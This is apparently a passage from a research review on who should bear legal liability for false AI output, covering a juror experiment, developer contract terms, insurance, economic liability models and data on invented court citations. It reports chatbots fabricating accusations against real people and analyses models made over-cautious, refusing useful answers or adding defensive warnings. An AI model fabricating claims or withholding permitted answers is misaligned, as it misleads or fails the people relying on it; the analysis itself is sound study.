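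Learning the legal rules changed few verdicts. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself, although the researchers had expected participants to adjust their percentages to get the victim past a threshold. Together, the rules raised the share of findings on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points. After participants learned about a threshold, 10 of 258 judgments crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that did not learn about it.

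Those who did cross the threshold gave other reasons or none. One lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to keep the claim from being barred, and repeated an earlier explanation almost word for word. Another raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51% by assuming that it had promised to keep the novel safe, a promise the case description did not mention.

### The proposed exception for generative AI

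Nguyen and colleagues propose that states with proportionate liability make an exception for generative AI. Parties who carelessly deployed or used it, and together caused a harm that cannot be divided, would be jointly and severally liable. The client could then collect $45,000 from the deployer instead of $15,000. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution.

Jurors might find an innocent company slightly at fault so that the victim could collect from it. The experiment tested this fairly directly, because in two of the cases the deployer had not contributed to the harm. Learning about joint and several liability raised the rate of findings against the deployer in those cases by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven points either way. The small estimate is reassuring, but it is too imprecise to rule out a meaningful effect.

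The exception would not help when blame moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgments. It would also make a deployer that was 30% at fault pay the share of an adviser who was 60% at fault. The researchers acknowledge that the extra liability could slow innovation at smaller companies, but expect the benefits to justify this.

The experiment is weaker evidence about fabricated output than about AI in general, because nobody in the four cases relied on a fact the model had made up. In the closest case, the diet case, the AI's plan was safe and carried a warning, and the friend's advice caused the injury. Jurors might blame users more when a quick check would have exposed the error. The participants all had degrees and decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate together. The study also treated the developer and the deployer as one company, so we cannot learn from it how jurors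 would divide fault between them.

### Terms that move the loss

Nguyen and colleagues leave the division of loss mainly to contract, because two corporations are well placed to negotiate it. Whittaker reports a similar view from the UKJT, but cautions that negotiation in practice is a different issue. A small clinic that rents a model online will usually have to accept the developer's standard terms.

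Those terms make the customer responsible for checking output. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require a deployer to decide where human review is appropriate and to warn its own users not to rely on factual claims in the output without checking them independently. A deployer that removes the warning from its chatbot therefore breaks its contract and weakens its position against its customers. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require individual users outside Europe to evaluate output for accuracy and to accept that they use it at their "sole risk".

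Liability caps limit what the customer can recover if the developer was at fault. Anthropic limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits and other indirect losses. The clause expressly covers negligence and strict product liability. Suppose the deployer pays $30,000 a year to a developer with such a cap, and owes 20 clients $45,000 each in damages because of the same invented regulation. The deployer pays $900,000 and can recover at most $30,000, however careless the developer was. OpenAI caps its liability to individual users at the greater of $100 or 12 months of payments, so someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240.

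An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability to third parties. In a May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with business customers, the deployer promises to cover third-party claims related to its applications. If the client sued the developer instead of the deployer and won $45,000, the developer could recover that amount from the deployer. The terms for individual users contain a similar promise that applies to businesses, so an advisory firm that had asked ChatGPT directly might have to reimburse OpenAI for a claim by the firm's client.

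Anthropic asks for a narrower indemnity, which covers claims about material the customer supplies and about uses that break certain rules. The duty to warn users is not one of those rules. In return, both developers promise to defend business customers against claims that the developers' services infringe intellectual property, but neither makes a comparable promise about false output.

### When the terms fail

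A contract ordinarily binds only the parties to it. The client and the builder never accepted the developer's terms, so a liability cap in those terms does not limit what they can claim from the developer. An indemnity from the deployer does not limit their claims either. It only entitles the developer to recover from the deployer what it has paid them, and if the deployer is insolvent, the developer bears whatever it cannot recover.

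Some contract terms are unenforceable even between the parties. Under English legislation, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. Other exclusions must be fair to consumers, and a business that relies on its standard terms against another business must usually show that they are reasonable. However, Anthropic's commercial terms are governed by Irish law for British customers, so a British deployer may be unable to rely on the English reasonableness test.

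Both developers choose California law for American customers, and it does not allow a company to contract out of liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. The state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that the rule also applies to clauses that only limit damages for wilful injury. OpenAI's business agreement lifts its liability cap for wilful misconduct and for gross negligence (an extreme departure from reasonable care).

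Such caps hold businesses to something close to an intent-based standard, even where the law makes developers liable for negligence. A deployer that proves ordinary carelessness recovers at most a year's fees, and it must prove something much nearer to recklessness to recover its full loss. Courts may rarely review these caps, because both developers' terms require private arbitration for most disputes.

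### Insurance

Insurance could fund a small deployer's indemnity and pay the penniless adviser's share. But some American insurers have begun to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and a category that includes defamation, and a narrower one removes only the last. A health company with the broad exclusion would have to pay the patient with the wrong dose from its own funds. Either exclusion would remove cover for the builder's claim.

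General liability policies would not normally cover the client's missed deadline anyway, because the loss is purely economic. The adviser would need professional indemnity insurance, which covers negligent advice. If that policy does not mention AI, it may well pay, since failing to look up a rule is negligent whether the wrong date came from a chatbot or an old textbook. But the American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for professional policies that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. An adviser whose policy has that exclusion could be insured and still be unable to compensate the client.

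A deployer's insurance may also not cover an indemnity it gives to a developer, because professional liability policies commonly exclude liability that a business has taken on only by contract.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious. An adviser who misreads a rule usually harms one client, but a faulty model update could give thousands of advisers the same wrong deadline on the same day. Insurers normally rely on losses being spread across unrelated customers and years. They also have few court awards from which to estimate what fabricated output costs.

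Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched one, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays damages and legal costs when an AI system performs worse than expected. It might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but it would not pay if a research assistant made up 1% of its deadlines, the same rate as when the insurer assessed it, even if one of those deadlines cost a client $50,000.

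## Which rule gives developers reason to reduce fabrication

Whoever expects to pay for a loss has a reason to prevent it, so a fault standard affects how developers build their models as well as who bears the client's $50,000 loss. Economists judge such rules by the benefits people get from an activity, minus the cost of precautions and the losses that still occur. A rule can do well by this measure even if models still fabricate some output, as long as each party takes every precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents.

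### Care and the amount of use

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) begins with accidents that only the injurer can prevent. For these accidents, both negligence and strict liability lead the injurer to take care. Under negligence, a developer takes the precautions that courts require because it then owes nothing. Under strict liability, it pays for every loss, so it takes any precaution that saves more than it costs, and these are the same precautions if courts set the negligence standard correctly.

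Negligence and strict liability have different effects on how much people do an activity. Shavell uses driving as an example. Careful drivers still cause some accidents, but under negligence they do not pay for them, so they may drive on a whim even when the trip is worth less to them than the expected harm to pedestrians. Under strict liability, drivers pay for every accident they cause, so they weigh that harm when deciding whether to drive.

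When the injurer is a company, this works through the price. In the deadline example, the expected loss was $10 per question, and a $3 source check halved it. Suppose that advisers never verify the answers, clients bear any losses the developer does not pay for, and the tool costs nothing else to run. Under negligence, the developer installs the check and competition brings the price down to $3. An adviser who values an answer at $6 buys it, although its total cost is $8, including $5 in remaining expected losses. Under strict liability, the price is $8, so the same adviser does the research by hand.

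In theory, a court could call it negligent to answer too many questions. Shavell doubts that courts could apply such a standard, because in the case of driving they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive. Deciding how many medical questions a chatbot ought to answer looks no easier.

His argument covers anything else that courts leave out of the standard of care, including research on safety technology. For fabricated output, that research may matter more than the amount of use. A court can ask whether a developer should have installed an existing source check, but it can hardly decide whether the developer should have spent another $50 million looking for better ways to make models abstain. Negligence therefore gives developers too little reason to do that research, while a strictly liable developer would compare the cost of the research with all the damages it might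 save.

Outside product liability, US courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) argues that courts should require only that the activity be dangerous. If courts agreed, the popularity of chatbots would no longer count against strict liability. Plaintiffs would still have to show that chatbots are dangerous enough, and the Hangzhou court thought a general chatbot's answers normally are not.

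Liability matters less when the injured party is a customer who understands the risk. If patients knew how often each health chatbot gave a wrong dose, they would avoid the worst ones, and developers would have reason to improve even without liability. If patients knew only the average risk, the developer of a safer chatbot could not charge more for its safety, so developers would need the threat of liability to take care, and a negligence rule would be enough. But if patients underestimated even the average risk, they would use chatbots too much under negligence. Strict liability would correct this by including the losses in the price, although Shavell limits the point to losses that money can compensate, which excludes a fatal dose.

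### When the other side can also take care

Many accidents also depend on the injured party's behaviour. Strict liability alone gives injured parties no reason to be careful if they can always recover their full loss. Adding a defence of contributory negligence, so that careless injured parties recover nothing, leads both sides to take care.

Each rule still leaves one side with no reason to limit its activity. Careful drivers drive too much under negligence, and careful pedestrians walk too much under strict liability with the defence. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the loss and on each side's care can solve both problems. Each side chooses the right amount of activity only if it bears the whole loss, and they cannot both bear it.

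He concludes that strict liability with the defence is better when limiting the injurer's activity matters more than limiting the victim's. The builder whom a chatbot accuses of fraud is a clear case, because the builder contributed only by running a business under a name that people ask about, which nobody wants to discourage.

This analysis fits the client's case less well, because the adviser is best placed to verify the deadline but is neither the developer nor the person who suffers the loss.

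### A model with developers, users and injured third parties

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, analyse this three-party situation. Their user is an expert, such as a doctor who must choose between prescribing an established drug and performing an operation. Events unfold in this order:

1. The developer decides how much to invest in accuracy and sets a price. The doctor knows the general state of the technology but cannot see this developer's investment.
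2. The doctor decides whether to buy the system. If so, it recommends for or against the operation. The recommendation is correct if the information behind it is sound, but no better than a coin toss if the system fabricated that information.
3. The doctor can pay to check a recommendation. Checking catches a share *m* of the fabrications.
4. The doctor chooses. The drug is safe. The operation benefits the doctor, but in a share *q* of cases it would injure the patient, at a cost of *H*.

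An injury also damages the doctor's reputation, whoever pays for it.

If the doctor pays for injuries, the doctor bears every consequence of the decision, so the doctor checks and operates only when it is worthwhile. But the developer invests nothing beyond the publicly known technology. If it spent $1 million making the system more accurate, doctors would not pay more because they could not see the improvement, and the developer would have no damages to avoid.

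A developer that must pay damages has a reason to invest in reducing fabrication. Let *a* be the probability that the system's information is sound. An unchecked recommendation leads to an injury when the operation would be harmful (probability *q*), the information is fabricated (1 − *a*) and the coin toss favours operating (one half), so the probability of injury is *q*(1 − *a*)/2. Raising *a* reduces the developer's expected damages at a rate of *qH*/2. If the doctor checks, some fabrications never cause harm, and the rate falls to (1 − *m*)*qH*/2.

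Suppose half of these operations would injure the patient, each injury costs $100,000, and checking catches 60% of fabrications. An extra percentage point of accuracy then saves the developer $250 per use if doctors do not check and $100 if they do. These marginal incentives alone do not predict how accurate the system will become, because that also depends on the cost of improving it and on whether doctors buy it.

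In this model, even a liable developer invests too little in accuracy, because accuracy also benefits doctors, who cannot see it and so do not pay for it directly. The fall from $250 to $100 also means that when users become better at catching fabrications, the developer may respond by making the system less accurate than it should be.

Making the developer pay also changes how doctors behave. Doctors can shift the loss to the developer by following the system's recommendation, so those who care little about their reputation stop checking it and operate too often. Some doctors who do care about their reputation make the opposite mistake and refuse to use the system, because they expect that they would not bother to check it.

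Dividing the loss is a compromise. If the developer bears 30% and the doctor 70%, the developer's saving per percentage point falls from $250 to $75, but the doctor has more reason to check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws a similar lesson from Shavell's work, that when several parties can each reduce harm, a party that never pays will invest too little in doing so. It criticizes the fact that the person who approves the last step is often liable while the designer of a faulty retrieval system is not.

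The results look different when a patient asks a chatbot about a dose. The patient already bears the loss from a wrong answer, so making users liable is the same as having no liability. That rule gives the patient a reason to check the answer, if they can, but gives the developer no reason to invest in reducing fabrication when nobody sees the investment.

### Why the best rule changes as models improve

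In this analysis, the one advantage of user liability over developer liability is that it encourages users to check output. That advantage is large when systems are unreliable and their output is easy to check. It disappears once a system is so accurate that checking is not worth anyone's time, while a liable developer still has a reason to improve the system.

De Chiara and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. An operation is worth 4 to the doctor and injures 30% of patients. Each injury costs 20, plus 4 in damage to the doctor's reputation. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of fabrications. Their formulas imply that a doctor who has to pay for injuries would not use a system whose information is sound less than about 14% of the time, would use it and check it between 14% and 89%, and would trust it without checking above 89%.

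Liability should move to the developer well before doctors can stop checking. With these numbers, it should move when the freely available technology is about 65% accurate. A liable developer would then raise accuracy to about 76%, and that gain is worth slightly more than the checks doctors would stop making.

The switching point depends heavily on the stakes. For example, the adviser's $10 check remains worthwhile until the tool fabricates only one deadline in 5,000. So users in one profession may still need to check a model's output carefully even if the model is accurate enough for routine questions in another.

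The argument for user liability also weakens if users have other reasons to check. In De Chiara and colleagues' analysis, developer liability always does better when users would check under either rule, because society then gets both the checks and the developer's investment. They attribute those other reasons to reputation, but professional discipline could have the same effect. A lawyer who faces suspension for filing an invented case has a strong reason to confirm that the case exists, even if the developer would compensate the client. Lay users don't face professional discipline, but few of them could check a dose anyway.

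### Making users pay unless they checked

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a conditional rule, under which the user pays for the harm if they did not check the output and the developer pays if they did. When a system is moderately accurate, this rule can lead users to check and developers to invest. Making users pay for all harm would be better in only a few situations.

The rule has three weaknesses. Users check too often, because a check protects them from liability even when it is unlikely to change their decision. They may also ignore what they find. A doctor who cares little about reputation could check, discover that the system had invented its evidence, and operate anyway. The developer would then have to pay, unless a court could establish what the doctor had found. Finally, when systems become very accurate, users stop checking and accept the small risk of having to pay. The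 developer then owes nothing and has no reason to improve the system further.

A court could reduce the first and last problems by asking whether a check was worthwhile, as it would in an ordinary negligence claim. An adviser whose tool fabricated one deadline in 10,000 could then skip the $10 check, and the developer would pay for the rare error. This rule resembles Shavell's strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, except that the user takes the victim's place. Courts would have to estimate error rates, and users who had taken reasonable care would still have no financial reason to avoid risky decisions.

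### When a developer should let a model answer

Developers also influence fabrication by deciding how confident a model must be before it answers. The calculation is the same as for a test that penalises wrong answers, with money in place of points. If a right answer earns the developer *b*, a wrong one costs it *D* and abstaining earns nothing, answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds *D*/(*b* + *D*).

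If the penalty for a wrong answer is 100 times the reward for a right one, answering is worthwhile only when the model is at least about 99% confident. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the ideal test penalty might reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical because harm varies with the question, the application and the users. Damages vary in this way because a court sets them after the harm has occurred, and the developer only has to predict them on average.

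The fault standard determines how much of the harm the developer takes into account. Suppose a correct deadline is worth $10 to an adviser, and the developer earns $1 from it. Because advisers catch most fabricated deadlines, each one costs clients only $1,000 on average. It costs the developer $1 in lost business.

| Whose calculation | Gain from a right answer | Cost of a wrong answer | Answer only above |
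|---|---|---|---|
| Society's | $10 | $1,000 | 99.0% |
| The developer's, under an intent-based standard, before any complaint | $1 | $1 | 50% |
| The developer's, under negligence, if it has met the standard of care | $1 | $1 | 50%, or a higher threshold if courts require one |
| The developer's, under strict liability | $1 | $1,001 | 99.9% |

Under an intent-based standard, the developer lets the model answer even when it is as likely to be wrong as right. A complaint changes the developer's incentive only for the statement it concerns. Under negligence, the developer also lets the model answer at those odds unless courts treat the model's confidence threshold for answering as part of reasonable care. A court that required a 99% threshold would get the ideal result, but it would need to know how valuable answers are, how much harm errors cause and how well the model's confidence matches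 its accuracy.

Strict liability makes the model too cautious in this example. An answer that is 99.5% likely to be right is worth about $5 to society on average, since the adviser gains $9.95 and clients lose $5. But the developer would lose about $4 on average by giving that answer, because it pays for the whole harm and receives only a tenth of the benefit. If the developer could charge the full $10, its threshold for answering would fall back to 99.0%.

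Nobody compensates people for the answers that an over-cautious model withholds. A client who relies on a false deadline has a claim, but a patient almost certainly has none when a chatbot refuses a question whose answer would have shown that a symptom was urgent. Negligence has an advantage here because, as Ramakrishnan emphasises, a court can count withheld answers as a drawback of a precaution.

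A developer can respond to different stakes only if its model can follow different confidence targets. The small models that Moon tested could hardly do this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports training a single model that can. An earlier method used a penalty that rose with the stated target, but this gave the model little direct signal for telling one target from another. The new method therefore changes how the target varies during training. A developer could require such a model to have 99% confidence for a question about a legal deadline and 50% for a pub quiz question.

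### Whether buyers can see accuracy

De Chiara and colleagues' case for making developers pay for harm depends heavily on users being unable to see how much developers invest in accuracy. If users could see how accurate each system was, those who had to pay for harm would pay more for accuracy, and developers would provide it without being liable. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, reached the same result for products such as cars and guns. Users who can see how safe a product is, and can afford to pay for any harm, demand the right safety features.

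Buyers can partly judge a model's accuracy from public tests such as Artificial Analysis', but they can misread the results. The website Live in the Future lists an accuracy of 57% for GPT-5.5, a model from earlier in 2026, and states that it gives about 1.5 false answers for every correct one. That ratio is impossible, because if 57% of the answers are correct, at most 43% are false, or about 0.75 for each correct one. The site appears to have divided the published hallucination rate, 86%, by the accuracy, but that rate covers only the questions the model did not answer correctly.

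Even a buyer who reads the accuracy figures correctly learns little from them about how accurate a model is on appeal deadlines in an obscure tribunal. Large deployers can run their own tests on the questions that matter to them. The difficulty of judging accuracy is therefore a much stronger reason to make developers liable to patients or one-person advisory firms than to large deployers.

### Reputation without liability

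The risk of losing customers after a bad answer can also push a company to reduce fabrication. Sarel's *Restraining ChatGPT* (2023) raises the possibility that accuracy will improve quickly enough without legal intervention.

*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) sets out how this could work for a service built on another company's model. Each period, the user pays a fee and the service decides how much effort to put into checking its output. The user cannot see that effort, but notices if a fabrication gets through and leaves for good. The service therefore keeps checking to avoid losing the user's future payments.

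Those payments limit how strong the incentive can be. Suppose an adviser pays $1,200 a year and would have stayed for five more years. The service risks losing $6,000 in fees when it gives a false deadline, but the adviser's client risks losing $50,000. The incentive also depends on the user noticing the error and knowing where it came from. Advisers usually learn of a missed deadline, but someone who repeats a false accusation about a builder may never discover that it was false, and the builder has no subscription to cancel.

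*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when one deployer checks AI output, it helps create tools, precedents and safety knowledge that everyone can use, including its competitors. Each deployer pays the full cost of its checking but receives only a small part of the benefit, so it checks too little. According to the paper, strict liability and compulsory insurance would raise what deployers are willing to spend on checking. Liability would make them account for the harm they cause, but it would not by itself reward them for what other companies learn from their checking.

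### Defendants who cannot pay

Liability has limited effect on people who could not pay the damages. An adviser with $10,000 and no insurance can lose at most $10,000 from a $50,000 error, so they will take less care and demand less accuracy than someone who could pay in full.

When users cannot pay for all the harm and are otherwise alike, Hay and Spier find that the best form of strict liability makes the user pay as much as possible and the manufacturer pay the rest. The adviser would pay $10,000 and the developer $40,000. The adviser would still take too little care, but the developer would have the right incentive to make the tool safer, and the tool's price would reflect the remaining harm.

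The rule can backfire when some users are much more dangerous than others and the manufacturer cannot tell them apart. In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make. Of its users, 99% cause no harm and value it at $12.99. The other 1% each cause $300 of harm, cannot pay for any of it and value the product at $310.01. If the manufacturer pays for the harm, it must charge everyone $13 to cover the production cost and the average harm of $3. The safe users then stop buying because the price is more than the product is worth to them. This leaves only the dangerous users, and the price rises to $310.

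A legal research tool could have the same problem if careful firms paid for the errors of firms that never check. But developers know more about their customers than this manufacturer does, and they could charge less to firms that let them confirm that someone opens each cited source. If developers lacked that information, wealthy firms might choose an extremely cautious tool just to avoid a price that includes other firms' unpaid damages, which would also be wasteful.

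Developers can be judgment-proof too. Liability gives a start-up with $1 million in assets little reason to prevent losses above that amount, because it could not pay for them. De Chiara and colleagues assume that both the developer and the user can pay in full, and accept that dropping this assumption would change the best rule and could justify regulating systems before they cause harm. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) treats inability to pay as one of four factors in choosing between liability and regulation. The others are who knows more about the risk, whether injured people will sue, and how much liability and regulation each cost to administer.

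### Losses that never reach court

Many people will not sue over a small loss, and some people with larger losses never discover the cause. Moffatt took Air Canada to a tribunal and won C$650.88 in damages, but most customers probably would not bring a claim for that amount.

Suppose only one in twenty clients who lose money because of a fabricated deadline recovers it. Under strict liability, the developer's expected damages per fabricated answer then fall from $1,000 to $50. With the $1 of lost business included, its threshold falls from 99.9% to about 98.1%, below the ideal of 99.0%. If one client in ten recovered, the threshold would be almost right, because the developer would pay a tenth of the harm and receive a tenth of the benefit. In practice, nothing makes the two shares match. They probably differ most for false statements about strangers, who often do not know the statements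 exist.

Courts could multiply damages, by twenty in the first case, to make up for claims that people never bring. But such awards would also bring back the excessive caution, and courts would have to guess how many people had not sued.

### Mistakes by courts

Negligence requires courts to decide which precautions were worthwhile, and a developer that expects them to make mistakes may take precautions that cost more than they save. The $6 source check would be one example, because it reduces expected losses per question by only $5, from $10 to $5. Suppose the developer thinks courts might wrongly require the check, and would hold a developer without it liable for the full $10 because nobody can tell which losses it would have prevented. The developer will install the check if it thinks the chance of that mistake is above 60%. If courts could limit damages to the $5 that the check would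 have saved, the developer would never install it, because the check costs more than the damages.

A strictly liable developer does not have this worry, because courts do not judge its precautions. It would face $10 in damages without the check and $11 in costs and damages with it, so it leaves the check out. Mistakes about the size of the loss can still change its decision. If juries award 50% more than clients lose, the developer would face $15 without the check and $13.50 with it, so it installs the check. Hay and Spier warn that excessive jury awards could discourage useful activity, and that holding manufacturers liable makes sense only if the benefits justify the added cost of litigation.

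This advantage of strict liability shrinks if the plaintiff must prove a design defect, because most US courts would then weigh the same precautions as in a negligence case and could make the same mistakes.

### How the rules compare

The table covers harm to people other than the user. It is based on three assumptions: buyers cannot see how much a developer has invested in accuracy, courts make no mistakes, and, except in the last row, everyone can pay damages.

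| Rule | Developer accuracy | User checking | Amount of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | Weak incentive, from reputation only | Weak incentive, from reputation only | Too much |
| User pays for all harm | No incentive for hidden investment | Efficient | Efficient for the accuracy available |
| Developer pays only if it knew; careless users pay | Weak incentive until someone complains | Strong incentive | Too much, because the price leaves out the remaining harm |
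| Developer pays if negligent; careless users also pay | Strong for precautions that courts can judge, weak for research | Strong incentive | Too much, for the same reason |
| Developer pays for all harm | Strongest incentive, though weaker when users catch errors | Weak unless reputation or discipline matters | Price includes the harm, but users take more risks and the model may refuse too often |
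| User pays unless they checked; then the developer pays | Some incentive while users check, none once they stop | Too much | Too much or too little |
| Developer pays unless the user skipped a worthwhile check | Strong incentive | Strong incentive | Price includes the harm, but careful users may still take too many risks |
| User pays what they can; developer pays the rest | Strong incentive if users can pay little | Limited by what users can lose | Price includes the shortfall and may drive away safe users |

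## Evidence on whether liability changes behaviour

The economic predictions assume that developers and users respond to the damages or penalties they expect. No published study appears to link a liability rule to the rate of fabrication in a developer's AI systems, so the most important prediction remains untested.

A study of whether liability leads developers to improve their models would be hard to run. Developers usually release the same model everywhere, so if one state changes its law, any improvement in the model also reaches the states used for comparison. Developers also replace models every few months and rarely publish error rates by subject.

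Comparing subject areas might work better than comparing jurisdictions. The EU's new product liability directive covers injuries caused by a wrong answer about a drug dose, but not financial losses caused by a wrong answer about a deadline. If models' answers about doses improve faster than their answers about deadlines once the directive applies, liability would be one possible explanation, although developers have other reasons to worry more about doses.

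### Cautious medical answers

The closest evidence about developers concerns how cautious their models are, not how often they fabricate. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese public hospital. They randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before their appointments and read the conversation logs. The chatbot attached a caution to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but in 94.5% of its mentions of diagnostic tests, it recommended them without caution.

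Chen and colleagues think this pattern reflects developers' legal exposure. A developer could face a claim if a patient takes a recommended drug and is harmed, whereas patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. OpenAI's published guidelines at the time listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as an objective.

The pattern fits that explanation but does not prove it. A careful doctor with no fear of lawsuits would also warn people about taking antibiotics on their own, and OpenAI's guidelines mention legal and reputational harm together. The experiment varied which patients had the chatbot but not its developer's liability, and it did not measure whether the answers were true. Developers may also use cautions mainly as a defence against legal claims. Chan (2026) points out in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* that developers can design the record on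 which their future liability depends, and a warning beside every drug improves that record even if the dose is wrong.

The experiment is better evidence that a developer's caution affects other people. Only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot, yet access lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%. It raised the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. It is unclear whether patients were better off, because some of the prescriptions that were not written may have been useful.

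### Counting invented citations

There is much more data on users, because courts publish their decisions about invented citations. The French researcher Damien Charlotin has collected these decisions since April 2025. He says his database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on fabricated material. It leaves out the presumably larger number of false citations that no court noticed.

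The total has grown quickly. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports 712 decisions worldwide by the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

New cases, however, have become less frequent during 2026. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would total about 200.

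This decline may shrink as Charlotin finds more decisions. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a tracker that listed 2,203 matters in October, 1,264 of them from 2026. If this is the same database, as seems likely from the figures, it then contained 939 decisions from earlier years, over 200 more than at the end of 2025. Even if the fourth-quarter figure rose by a third, it would still be well below the third-quarter figure, so the decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

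Britain does not show the same decline. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of confirmed and suspected cases. It had 76 cases on 3 September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 eight weeks later (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). The list is small, and some of the additions may be older cases.

### Whether sanctions reduced them

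While the number of cases was rising, many observers concluded that sanctions did not work. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) found that American judges had fined individual lawyers between $250 and $7,500 under Rule 11, and inferred from the rise in cases that these fines had failed to deter. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reached a similar view after identifying more than 1,000 filings with invented citations. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

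A rising number of recorded cases is weak evidence that liability has failed to change behaviour, because the number also depends on how many people use AI and what share of errors courts catch. Suppose that in one year people file 10,000 documents written with AI, 2% contain an invented citation, and courts catch a quarter of those. That adds 50 cases. The next year people file 40,000 such documents, 1% contain an invented citation, and courts catch half of those. That adds 200 cases, even though the error rate has halved.

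AI use has certainly risen. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed in two California counties in 2026, excluding debt collection, show signs of AI use. Detection has probably improved too, since judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for.

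The recent fall is also weak evidence that sanctions work. Charlotin attributes it mainly to better models and tools, but tests by Liu and colleagues only partly support that explanation. The researchers had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of invented citations fell from about 25% in the earliest models to 1.23% in a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025. The tests did not include any 2026 models, which may well be more accurate.

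Courts have also imposed some harsher penalties. The law firm Steptoe describes a case from June 2026 in which a federal judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from a dispute and barred two of them from her district for two years. That order cannot explain the start of the decline, because the count had already fallen from the first quarter to the second.

A lawyer's chance of a fine may be falling. Langham (2026) gives American figures from Charlotin's database. In 2025 there were 524 cases and 97 monetary sanctions, or about 19 per 100 cases. By late July 2026 there had been 668 more cases but only 58 more monetary sanctions, or about 9 per 100. Referrals to disciplinary authorities fell from 11 per 100 cases to 3. These figures also cover people without lawyers, so the rates may have fallen only because such people make up more of the cases.

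Hicks notes that most cases in the database involve people who represent themselves. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that New York's state courts were not imposing large fines on these litigants. If sanctions deter, invented citations should fall faster among lawyers than among people who face little risk of a fine. A researcher testing this would have to allow for lawyers' better research tools and additional training.

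Another possible test is in Oregon, where in December 2025 the Court of Appeals set a penalty of $500 for each false citation, according to ComplexDiscovery. Researchers could check every citation in random samples of briefs filed before and after that date in Oregon and a neighbouring state. This would include false citations that judges missed. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

Sanctions may also deter delay and concealment after an error, rather than careless research. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and found that candour, delay and concealment often affect the severity of the consequences. A lawyer who knows this has a strong reason to confess quickly after being caught, but less reason to look up every citation beforehand.

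### What companies did after complaints

Companies have often changed their products after someone complained about false output. On 30 October 2025, US senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google that its open model Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her and cited links that did not support it. Within about two days, Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, saying it had never meant Gemma to be a consumer tool for factual questions. Developers could still use the model through Google's programming interface, so the withdrawal changed who was likely to use Gemma but not how often it fabricated.

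OpenAI responded narrowly when Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue it in 2023. ChatGPT had described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. By late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write his name. After Robby Starbuck sued Meta over false statements by its chatbot, Meta settled in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser on political bias.

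None of these episodes can isolate the effect of liability, because legal pressure and bad publicity came at the same time. Blackburn's letter was public, she could vote on laws that affect Google, and Starbuck had sued Google over similar output days earlier. Google might have withdrawn Gemma even if no court could have awarded damages.

Publicity alone can be enough to make a company change its product. In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews recommended putting glue on pizza, and screenshots spread widely. Google announced more than a dozen technical changes within about a week, although the main threat was ridicule rather than a lawsuit. A lawsuit also doesn't guarantee that a company will fix the problem. Google's search was still producing the false claim about Wolf River Electric eight months after Wolf River sued.

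To separate the effect of legal threats from that of embarrassment, a researcher would need complaints that carried a legal threat but stayed confidential, or equally embarrassing errors for which the company could not be sued. Companies hold the records of confidential complaints and have little reason to release them. The researcher would also need fabrication rates from before and after the company responded. A blocked name or a withdrawn product shows that the company reacted, but not whether errors that nobody reported became less common.

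### Malpractice law and patient safety

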